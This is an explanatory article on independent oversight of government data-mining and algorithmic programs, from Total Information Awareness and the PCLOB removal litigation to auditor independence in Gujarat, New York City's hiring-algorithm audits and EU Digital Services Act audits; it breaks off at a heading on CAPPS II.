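# Independent oversight of data-mining and algorithmic programs, and its application to machine learning

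## Data-mining programs and the idea of independent oversight

Data mining uses computers to search large collections of records for patterns or links that single records do not show. Banks and insurers use it to catch fraud. Governments have used it for more than two decades to look for terrorists, fraudsters and other offenders, often in secret and often by searching the records of people nobody suspects. Legislators and advisory bodies have therefore asked for independent oversight of such programs, meaning review by people who are not controlled by the organisation under review and have the power to obtain what they need.

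### Searches, rules and errors

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security*, a 2008 overview for members of the US Congress, contrasts data mining with a database query. Someone running a query checks a guess, such as that people who buy hammers also buy nails. Data-mining software compares many variables at once and picks out unusual or frequent combinations, including ones nobody thought to look for.

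Government searches come in two forms. A subject-based search starts from a known person or identifier and looks for connections, as when an investigator looks up which numbers a suspect's phone has called. A pattern-based search starts from a profile or model and looks for unknown people who fit it, such as everyone who took flying lessons and then paid cash for a one-way ticket. An investigator normally has some reason for suspicion before making a subject-based search. In a pattern-based search, the match itself is the reason for suspicion, and the computer has to search the records of a great many innocent people to find it.

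The profile may be a rule that a person wrote. For example, an official may decide that the computer should flag any insurance claim filed within a month of the policy's start, and a reviewer can read that rule and dispute it. With machine learning, the software instead derives the rule from past cases, each marked fraudulent or honest, by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the marks as closely as possible. Nobody writes out the resulting rule, which may consist of thousands of numbers or far more. The Congressional Research Service already counted such methods among the tools of data mining in 2008. The computer scientist Venkatasubramanian (2023) told a US Senate committee that deep learning, a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, has proven most powerful on images, text, audio and video.

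There are few examples of terrorism for a system to learn from. The Congressional Research Service observed that a model of credit-card fraud can draw on millions of past cases, while terrorist plots are rare and differ from one another. Developers can test a model on known terrorists, but success on that test does not show that the model would find a terrorist who behaves differently.

Hand-written and learned rules both make mistakes. They can wrongly flag a person or case, which is a false positive, or fail to flag one they should have, which is a false negative. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were rightly flagged. If a program flags 1,000 people and 10 of them were rightly flagged, its precision is 1 per cent and the other 990 are false positives. Precision does not measure how many cases the program missed, and in counterterrorism a miss may be discovered only after an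 attack.

### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness (TIA), a pattern-based program, set off the American debate. It was the central project of the Information Awareness Office, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, opened in January 2002. John Poindexter, who led the office, was a retired admiral whom the public knew mainly for his alleged part in the Iran-contra scandal of the Reagan years. DARPA renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness in May 2003.

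In a speech in August 2002, Poindexter explained that people who plan an attack have to travel, buy things and move money, and that these transactions leave records. The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reconstructs the design from unclassified documents. Software would search in bulk through records of passport, visa and driver's licence applications, car rentals, and purchases of airline tickets and chemicals. It would connect these with events such as arrests, look for patterns that suggested terrorist planning, and only then identify the people behind the matching transactions, whom the authorities could investigate in the ordinary way. The model case was the September 11 plot. The hijackers had trained to fly level but showed no interest in takeoff or landing, had bought one-way tickets late and with cash, had received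 foreign deposits, and had left telephone records that linked them. None of these acts was unlawful by itself, and investigators had drawn up the pattern after the fact from a single plot.

DARPA presented this work as research that would use only data the government could lawfully obtain. Most of the databases were privately held, however, and together they could hold traces of most Americans' daily lives. The size of the program was also in dispute. DARPA gave a budget of about $54 million for fiscal years 2003 to 2005. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that this covered only the budget line called TIA. EFF (2003) added the related programs described in DARPA's own report and arrived at about $140 million for 2003 alone.

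The managers recognised the privacy problem and paid for work on it. Their main idea was selective revelation, in which an analyst queries the records through a barrier and receives a summary that identifies nobody. Engineers at the PARC research centre were developing a "privacy appliance" for this purpose, a separate device whose controls would be independent of the government. It would block queries that could single out ordinary citizens, release identities only to authorised users, and keep a log that nobody could alter. The National Research Council found that the scheme lacked detail. Even if two databases each release only safe summaries, merging them may still identify people, and the designers had not explained how analysts could make use of blurred data.

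Early in 2003, Congress required a report on TIA within 90 days. That September, section 8131 of the defense appropriations act prohibited spending on TIA or any successor. The Congressional Research Service connects the outcome with months of bad publicity, partly due to Poindexter's past and a logo that showed an all-seeing eye on top of a pyramid, gazing at the globe. Government Executive's *Pentagon failed to study privacy issues in data-mining effort, IG says* (2004) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general concluded in December 2003 that the technology could prove valuable, but that DARPA could have done more to minimise the possibility of abuse. These objections concerned privacy and trust, and did not settle whether the search would have worked.

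Section 8131 also made an exception to the funding ban for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" described in a classified annex, provided that agencies used them only in military operations abroad or in foreign intelligence conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-citizens. According to the National Research Council, much of the research then moved from DARPA to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency, with new project names and often under the same contracts. The Council relied on documents and intelligence sources cited by the magazine *National Journal*, and it warned that its account of TIA might be incomplete. It concluded that Congress had driven the work out of public view and cut off the money for privacy research, including the PARC device.

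### What the 2004 advisory committee asked for

While Congress was still deciding, Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, appointed eight private citizens to a Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee led by Newton Minow, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. Their report, *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism* (2004), called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends." It said DARPA had seemed insensitive to privacy, presented the program badly and described it inconsistently. The committee considered data mining a vital tool against terrorism, but warned that its use without adequate grounds on people who had done nothing suspicious risked becoming a modern version of the general searches that the Bill of Rights was meant to prevent.

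The committee defined data mining broadly, as any search of electronic databases of information about US persons (citizens and permanent residents) by or for the government. The definition covers both subject-based and pattern-based searches, although the report deals separately with searches that rest on suspicion of a particular person. The committee also found that TIA was one of many such programs. John Marsh, a former secretary of the Army who sat on the committee, cited a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, in testimony that appears in the House Judiciary Committee's *Privacy and Civil Liberties in the Hands of the Government Post-September 11* (2005). The GAO had counted 122 federal data-mining efforts involving personal information, of which 88 were running and 34 were planned. Thirty-six of the 122 drew on data from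 private companies.

Seven of the committee's twelve recommendations concerned the Defense Department, and five concerned the government as a whole. The first safeguard was a written finding that the head of the agency would have to sign before a program could start. It would state the program's purpose, why the program needed the data, whether the data suited that use, what would happen to the people identified, and why no less intrusive method would do. The agency head would also have to be satisfied that the system worked, that its rate of false positives was acceptable given the consequences for those flagged, and that there was a procedure for correcting false positives. The systems would have to use as little data as possible, hide identities wherever practicable, keep a tamper-resistant record of who had looked at which data, and undergo regular audits.

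These measures were all internal, and Marsh told the House Judiciary Committee that they could not replace outside accountability. The advisory committee wanted agencies to get a judge's approval before running searches that used identifiable information about US persons. The judge would preferably sit on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which considers national-security surveillance in secret. The court could approve a single search or an entire program, and in an emergency it could rule afterwards. Each agency's head and privacy officer would brief Congress together at least once a year, and each chamber would name one committee to receive all the reports.

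Marsh called the outside checks the committee's "strongest—and most controversial" proposals. The Computing Research Association's *DOD Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee Releases Final Report* (2004) pointed to a *Washington Post* article in which Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, objected particularly to requiring court authorisation. Marsh argued that when a program is secret, the public can take some confidence from knowing that an independent judge has seen it. The emergency clause and the option of approving whole programs partly address concerns about delay. They also weaken the check, since a judge who approves a program once may never see the searches agencies later make under it.

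### Who, when, how and what

Four years later, the legal gap that had troubled the advisory committee was still open. The US Supreme Court had held in the 1970s that people have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they have given that information to a company. Agencies could therefore obtain much of the data used in data mining with "little or no third-party supervision," the National Research Council wrote in 2008, and no statute set substantive limits on what they did with it. The council argued for limits on use and procedures to ensure that agencies followed them. It thought restricting collection would not help much, because the intrusion came from combining many items that were individually harmless.

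The council wanted agencies to evaluate every such program, classified or not, before it began and regularly while it ran. The criteria included effectiveness as well as lawfulness and privacy. An appendix on independent oversight provided a way to compare the bodies that might do the checking, based on who they are, when they review programs, how they can investigate, and what happens to their findings.

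Who should review a program is a question of independence. People tend to suspect that an organisation that controls its own reviewers will hide or play down their findings, and the National Research Council thought this suspicion was often warranted. Reviewers need enough distance to be free of sympathy, pressure and conflicts of interest, but they must also know the work well enough to judge it. The council cited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a cautionary example. Many analysts believed that its accounting firm had the expertise to flag the fraud but failed to do so because it lacked independence.

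As to "when", oversight can come before, during or after an activity:

- Planning oversight, or prior approval, examines a proposal before any work begins. Ethics boards do this for medical experiments, and the FISA court did it for about 2,000 surveillance plans a year, with very few refusals.
- Execution oversight, or monitoring, goes on while the work does, as with government inspectors in meat packing or banking. It is laborious and dull, and inspectors who spend every day among the staff may grow close to them. The Federal Reserve has strict rules on its examiners' personal contacts with bank employees for this reason.
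- Retrospective review looks at what an organisation has already done. The yearly audit of a company's accounts is the standard case.

How a board conducts oversight depends partly on its power to investigate. Some boards only read what the organisation sends them and listen to presentations. Others can question staff, and some can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. A visit of a day or two may miss a problem, while a long review burdens the organisation. A thorough inquiry might go beyond the agency's files and survey the travellers or visa applicants the program affects.

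The "what" part of the framework concerns the effect of the results, for which the council relied mostly on publicity. If only the administrators under review receive a report, they may ignore it. Publication makes change more likely, and a timetable with a later check on progress may also help. Dissenting members should be able to add a minority report. This part of the framework does not oblige an agency to act on a board's findings, although a court can stop a plan by withholding approval.

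The council also borrowed a distinction from political science between "patrolling streets" and "fighting fires." Patrols are scheduled, regular reviews. Fire-fighting starts after an alarm, usually a scandal or a visible failure, and appeals to politicians because it draws media coverage. Patrols take more effort but can prevent problems. Congress's treatment of TIA was fire-fighting, with an outcry, a demand for a report and a ban all within about a year. Regular reviews might have continued to cover the research after it moved elsewhere.

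The framework is a checklist drawn from existing institutions, and the council did not measure which arrangements catch more errors. It also had little record to measure. In an inventory of government data-mining programs attached to the same study, the National Academies could not tell whether independent experts had reviewed the performance of any program.

### From data mining to algorithms

The four questions can also be asked about programs that don't involve terrorism or databases. In November 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in an opinion article in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, that the dangers of faulty, biased or malicious algorithms call for independent oversight. He gave the reason that algorithms had become "increasingly vital to national economies, defense, and healthcare systems," as quoted in Quartz's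 *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*.

*Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), a lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in London, kept the three moments of review almost unchanged: planning oversight, continuous monitoring and retrospective analysis. Its model for monitoring was the Federal Reserve, and its model for review after a failure was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Shneiderman also wanted a similar board for algorithms. The lecture named independence and subpoena power, as the 2008 framework had, and added the power to enforce recommendations, where the council had relied on publicity.

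Oversight of learned systems needed other additions. The principles listed in the lecture say that builders should keep a description of how they collected their training data, and that institutions should record models, data and decisions so that others can audit them. A reviewer can start with the rule itself if it was written by hand, but much of the explanation for a learned rule's bad decision may lie in the training examples. Shneiderman also listed the principle that institutions should answer for an algorithm's results even if nobody can explain how it produced them. Shneiderman's later essay in *The Hill*, summarised by Maryland Today, explicitly named machine learning as a possible source of biased decisions about jobs, loans and criminal accusations.

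Many governments preferred a simpler safeguard, requiring a human official to supervise the algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such rules can legitimise tools that agencies should not use at all, and that they direct attention to the operator and away from the vendors and agency leaders who chose the system. It would instead require an agency to justify adopting the algorithm, produce evidence that any human supervision improves outcomes, and open the decision to democratic participation. The advisory committee of 2004 had also placed the burden of proof on agencies when it asked their heads for a signed finding, but the 2021 proposal asks for evidence about the human supervisors as well as the software.

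The next sections cover who oversees these programs, then approval, testing, monitoring and the investigation of failures. Later sections cover audits of the learned models that governments use, the difficulties machine learning creates for auditors, and outside oversight of the companies building the most capable AI models.

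## Who oversees, and what keeps them independent

An organisation can weaken its overseers by choosing or dismissing them, controlling their budget or deciding what they can publish, even if it lets them see every document. Reviewers who are protected on all these points may still lack staff who understand the program. The table compares a private auditor with five public overseers, including the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews US counterterrorism programs.

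| Overseer | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who pays | Expertise | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA court | Chief justice, from sitting federal judges | Congress, by impeachment | Congress, through the courts' budget | Law, with outside advisers in some cases | Executive branch, which declassifies opinions |
| PCLOB | President, with Senate consent | President, subject to a pending appeal | Congress | Privacy law and some technology | The board, except for classified matter |
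| Inspector general of a large US agency | President, with Senate consent | President, after notice to Congress | Congress, in a separate line of the agency's budget | Auditing and close knowledge of the agency | The inspector general, except for classified matter |
| GAO | President, with Senate consent, usually from a list that congressional leaders draw up | Congress | Congress | Auditing, economics and technology | GAO, except for classified matter |
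| EU data protection authority | Parliament, government, head of state or an independent body | National law decides, but only for serious misconduct or loss of qualifications | The state, through a separate budget | Data protection law, with technical staff in varying numbers | The authority |
| Private auditor | The audited organisation | The audited organisation | The audited organisation | Depends on the firm | The audited organisation, unless a law requires publication |

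Judges have the most secure tenure. The eleven members of the FISA court hold life appointments on other federal courts, and the chief justice assigns them to surveillance cases for up to seven years. A president who dislikes a ruling can appeal it but cannot dismiss the judge. The court's weakness is that it usually hears only the government's side, although since 2015 it has been able to consult outside advisers with security clearance when a case raises a new question.

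The court also depends on executive officials to declassify its opinions before the public can read them. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the Trump administration of misusing Section 702, the law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, and of illegally hiding the misuse from the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has sued over the late release of a surveillance ruling, according to PPC Land's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*.

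Inspectors general, such as the Pentagon official who examined Total Information Awareness, work inside the agencies they review. They know the agency well and can subpoena outsiders. The agency's head can stop an audit only in narrow circumstances, mostly concerning national security. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice before dismissing an inspector general and, since 2022, detailed reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing either. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) discusses these dismissals alongside the removals at PCLOB, which happened the same month and drew less attention.

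The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution that cites one of the causes listed in law. GAO publishes most of its reports and tracks whether agencies act on them, but it cannot make them act. It does much of its work at the request of congressional committees, so it may never review a program that no committee asks about.

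Data protection authorities in the European Union have both secure tenure and power over the organisations they review. They can demand access to records, order an organisation to stop processing data, and impose fines. EU law requires that they act with complete independence. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice enforced this requirement, ruling that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's six-year term early, even though it did so as part of a reorganisation. But national security falls outside EU law, so a European program comparable to Total Information Awareness might answer to a different and weaker national body.

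### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Congress created PCLOB within the White House in 2004, after the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11 recommended an executive branch board to protect civil liberties. The trial judge, Reggie Walton, recounts the board's history in an opinion attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's appeal filing, *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). Its members served "at the pleasure of the President" and worked under the president's general supervision. They could see classified records but could not issue subpoenas. If someone outside the government refused a request, the board could only notify the attorney general.

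This arrangement failed in 2007, when the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report to Congress without telling the members beforehand. One change deleted a passage about anti-terrorism programs that intelligence officials themselves considered potentially problematic for civil liberties. Lanny Davis, a member of the board, resigned in response and later told a House subcommittee that "it simply was not possible to have independent oversight" while the White House treated the members as its own staff.

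Congress rebuilt the board in August 2007 as an independent agency within the executive branch. All five members would need Senate confirmation and would serve six-year terms, and no more than three could belong to the same party. Congress deleted the clauses that had members serve at the president's pleasure and placed the board under the president's supervision. It also required the board to report to Congress and the president at least twice a year, include any minority views, and publish as much as secrecy laws allow.

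The statute left two gaps. First, the board still could not issue subpoenas itself. It could ask the attorney general to subpoena someone outside the executive branch, but the attorney general could refuse by explaining why in writing. The attorney general also oversees the FBI, one of the agencies the board reviews. Second, Congress deleted the old rule on dismissal without replacing it, so the statute did not specify acceptable reasons for a president to remove a member.

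PCLOB needs three members for a quorum, without which it cannot carry out many of its duties. The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the board had no members until the Senate confirmed four people in August 2012. It had no full-time chair, the only member who could hire staff, until May 2013. A few weeks later Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, disclosed the agency's bulk collection of phone records, which became the subject of the board's best-known report. PCLOB lost its quorum again in early 2017 and regained it in October 2018. Slow nominations by presidents and slow confirmations by the Senate were enough to leave the board without a quorum, even though no one was dismissed.

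In January 2025, the White House deliberately forced members off the board. On 21 January, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, a White House official emailed members asking them to resign within two days. The official gave no reason and said the White House would terminate the positions of those who did not resign. The board then had three Democratic members and one Republican, Beth Williams. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, refused to resign and kept working until 27 January. Williams was the only member left.

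PCLOB continued to work with only one member, and in April 2026, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire, it issued a staff report that largely praised the surveillance program. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* reports that the staff found significant intelligence value in the program and better compliance after recent reforms. The staff also warned that the FBI's declining searches for Americans' information might reflect hesitation that could cause it to miss threats. This warning departed from PCLOB's earlier focus on misuse of the data.

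Critics objected mainly to who had produced the report. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov that Congress had designed the board to be independent and multi-member, and that it was now neither. Hamadanchy described the report as the work of a single member who prioritized supporting the administration and the intelligence agencies. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected that the only member left, Williams, was a former Trump appointee. Williams had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. PCLOB's spokesperson answered that the agency "continues to produce professional staff reports" under rules the board adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

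This defence shows that the staff had authority to publish. It does not address independence, because the 2024 board adopted its rules before the president removed the members who might have disagreed. The objection does not show that any particular finding was wrong, and the staff could still see classified records that outside critics could not. But the public lost the chance to compare opposing views based on the same evidence. In 2023 the full board split three to two over Section 702. The majority wanted court approval for searches about Americans, and Williams and another Republican explained their disagreement in a separate statement. In 2026 Williams had no colleague who could write such a statement.

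### Where the removed members' lawsuit stands

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025 and initially won. On 21 May, Judge Walton acknowledged that the statute did not expressly limit removal but found that the board's structure and function clearly implied a limit. Congress had moved the board out of the White House, deleted the provision that members serve at the president's pleasure, and added fixed terms and a party-balance requirement. Walton considered such a limit constitutional for this board and ordered the two members reinstated.

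The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that order on 1 July. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges explained that Congress must use very clear language to restrict the president's power of removal. Courts have occasionally inferred such a restriction, but only for bodies that decide cases, and PCLOB analyses and advises. The members had argued that their removal left the board without a quorum. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard a similar argument about other agencies and had still let those removals stand for the time being.

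The judges refused a rehearing later that month, according to a summary of the litigation, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025). On 1 October they put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a case about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025), which it did in June 2026. The PCLOB appeal was apparently still open in mid-November, since *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with the removed members.

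A victory would now return only LeBlanc, whose term runs until January 2028, to a seat. Felten's term ended in January 2025, and the law allowed him to stay for at most one more year while waiting for a successor. LeBlanc and Williams would be one member short of a quorum unless the president and the Senate filled other seats.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The case that delayed the appeal concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. President Trump dismissed Slaughter and another Democrat in March 2025. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Trump alleged none of these and said instead that their service did not fit the administration's priorities. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) appeared to protect them. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld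 the same provision because it found that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and involved none of the president's executive power.

On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone and makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully carried out. Because nobody can do this alone, the president relies on officers who act as deputies. Roberts reasoned that if the president cannot dismiss them, the president cannot fairly answer for what they do, and voters cannot tell whom to blame. "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability," he wrote, quoting an earlier decision.

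Roberts also doubted that protected agencies had ever been independent of politics. He argued that an agency cut off from the president tends to depend more on Congress, and that Congress may well have used *Humphrey's Executor* to take more power for itself.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that Congress and presidents of both parties had created such agencies since 1887 because they wanted some decisions to rest on expertise and judgement as well as on who held office. The dissent also described how the safeguards depend on one another. Reserving seats for both parties means little if the president can dismiss everyone from the other party. A president can also cut short a long fixed term, or dismiss enough members to leave only the chair. The FTC had two members left when the Court ruled, and PCLOB had been down to one for almost a year and a half.

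The majority's argument is weaker where programs are secret. Voters can hold a president responsible for a surveillance program only if they learn what it does, and PCLOB was one of the few bodies that could examine such programs and publish an account. Under the majority's opinion, Congress can still get such an account by creating independent agencies to help with its own work, but it may not "foist those agencies upon the President."

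### What the decision means for oversight bodies

The ruling removes protection from officials who enforce laws, make binding rules or decide disputes for an executive agency like the FTC. It does not settle the status of every presidential appointee. Roberts repeated a distinction from an earlier case between the power to bring lawsuits, which is executive, and powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which might serve only to assist Congress. The opinion also left open the status of some specialised courts, including the Tax Court.

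The members of PCLOB can use the distinction about investigation, because their board issues no binding rules, brings no lawsuits and decides no cases. MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025) reports that eleven members of Congress had already argued in a brief that the 2007 law expanded the board's duties to Congress. The government can answer that PCLOB also advises the president, and that the D.C. Circuit judges placed it in the executive branch and wrote that its members report only to the president. The appeals court may never need to choose between these arguments. If it finds that Congress wrote no limit on removal, the president wins whether or not the Constitution would have allowed one.

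Other dismissed officials have had little success. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that, the day after the FTC ruling, the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal by a former member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about their dismissals. The refusal set no precedent, but it left in place a ruling that upheld the former member's dismissal.

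The Federal Reserve did better in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. The Court refused, five to four, to let the president remove a governor, Lisa Cook, while the case continued. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the majority relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Congress had kept those banks outside full presidential control because the founders feared political manipulation of money, and the Court regarded the Federal Reserve as the banks' successor. Both the National Research Council and Ben Shneiderman had used the Federal Reserve as a model for continuous monitoring. A new regulator of algorithms could copy the Federal Reserve's methods of examination, but it would have no comparable history to justify protecting its members from removal.

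Under the ruling, the president could probably dismiss the members of a US oversight board that can stop a program, impose penalties or enforce its recommendations, as Shneiderman wanted, because such a board looks more like an executive agency. Members of a board that only investigates and reports have a better claim to protection from dismissal, but agencies can ignore the board. Sotomayor's list of bodies that the decision may affect includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters much as Shneiderman's proposed board would investigate algorithmic failures.

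GAO, by contrast, works for Congress. The president nominates the comptroller general but cannot dismiss one, and GAO's audits help Congress make laws and supervise spending. Working for Congress also limits GAO's powers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not let the comptroller general determine spending cuts that the president would have to carry out, because an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. GAO can therefore obtain records and publish findings about a data-mining program, but Congress could not give it the authority to shut the program down.

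Federal courts belong to a third branch, and the Constitution gives their judges tenure. A court can also stop a program, which neither GAO nor PCLOB can do. But it has to wait for a case, and someone searched by a secret program may never find out and so never sue. The FISA court avoids this problem only because the law requires the government to seek its approval.

### Auditors whom the client pays

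A private auditor's client can hire a different firm the next year without dismissing anyone, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to report what the client hopes to read. The Enron scandal is a suggestive example, but a single case is not enough to tell how common the problem is. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured it in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

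Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, selected at random, continued under the old rules. For the others, the researchers changed the auditor's incentives in several ways:

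- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they linked part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

The researchers also repeated measurements at factories under the old rules to compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. Under those rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Reported readings clustered just below the legal limit, where few of the repeat measurements fell. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

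Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the factory did not choose or pay them. This makes it hard to blame the false readings on a few dishonest audit firms. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment of auditors.

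The experiment mostly tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to check than an algorithm. A second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the readings. A second auditor of a hiring system would need the employer's data on applicants and would have to agree with the first on what counts as unfair treatment. Even so, the Gujarat experiment provides unusually direct evidence that an auditor's source of income can affect the findings.

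### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, the client still pays the auditor. The law covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use it only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. The auditor cannot have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the audit fee does not count against independence.

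The audit is mainly a calculation. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the share of candidates the software selects by the share for the most often selected group. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit also does not test whether the software predicts who will do the job well.

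For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues investigated compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that candidates should receive. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the rules cover only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An employer that decides its tool is not covered can post nothing, and an outsider cannot tell whether it is evading the law or uses no such software. Employers also have a reason to stay silent, because publishing an unfavourable ratio could provide evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

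The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who does not answer to the city's mayor, examined enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools in two years. Operators at the city's information line misdirected three quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made about such tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

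The comparison with Gujarat suggests that changing who pays the auditor would not have been enough in New York. Most of the employers the students checked had posted no audit, and the enforcing agency was unlikely to hear about it. Applicants rejected by software may not know that software was involved, so a system that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

### Digital Services Act audits and lessons from other fields

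The European Union closed some of these gaps in its Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission publishes a list of these services, so a large platform cannot decide for itself that the law does not apply to it. Auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the act, including the duty to assess and reduce the risks from its recommendation algorithms. The company must give them access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions.

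The act also bars an audit firm from providing certain other services to the platform in the 12 months before or after the audit, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The firm's fee cannot depend on the result. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will follow the recommendations or why it will not. The platform must publish this report and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential information. The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, most of them by large accounting firms.

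These rules still let the platform choose and pay its auditor, two of the conditions that the researchers changed in Gujarat. The act also has no routine system for someone else to repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests. The European Commission can investigate on its own and fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, so an auditor who overlooks a serious violation risks embarrassment. But an occasional investigation is a weaker incentive than the repeat measurements in Gujarat, where any reading might be checked within days.

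*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, surveys how other fields handle such problems, using audits in finance, the environment and health, including the Gujarat experiment. It distinguishes auditors under contract to the company from outsiders such as academics, journalists and advocacy groups. A contract usually brings access to data and staff, but it also gives the company influence over the scope of the work and the release of its results, a problem that recurs when AI companies hire evaluators. Outsiders can choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they often have to rely on what they can collect through a public website, and the company may close their accounts or threaten to sue.

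Raji and colleagues conclude that requiring more audits will not by itself make algorithms accountable, and they propose institutions to support outside auditors. A national system for reporting incidents would help auditors decide which algorithms to examine. An oversight board would set standards, accredit auditors and help them obtain access under controlled conditions. Companies would have to respond publicly to audit findings, and outside auditors would have legal protection from retaliation. In finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron, already does part of what the proposed oversight board would do. It inspects audit firms, can discipline them, and draws its budget mainly from fees on listed companies as a group.

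## Approval before a program may run

To get prior approval, an organisation submits its plan for a program or search to an outside reviewer. The reviewer checks the plan against a standard, which may be a list of conditions or a legal test such as necessity. If the reviewer refuses, the organisation lacks the money or legal authority to go ahead and must revise the plan, appeal or give up.

Reviewing a whole program can reveal different problems than reviewing a single search. Someone reviewing a program looks at its design, data, expected errors and safeguards, and may notice that it would flag too many innocent people. A judge considering a single search may find too little evidence about one person to justify it, but learns little about how the program treats everyone else. The FISA court does both kinds of review. It rules on wiretaps of individual suspects. It also reviews, once a year,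 the rules for how agencies choose foreign targets under Section 702 and handle what they collect, but it does not approve each target.

### From CAPPS II to Secure Flight

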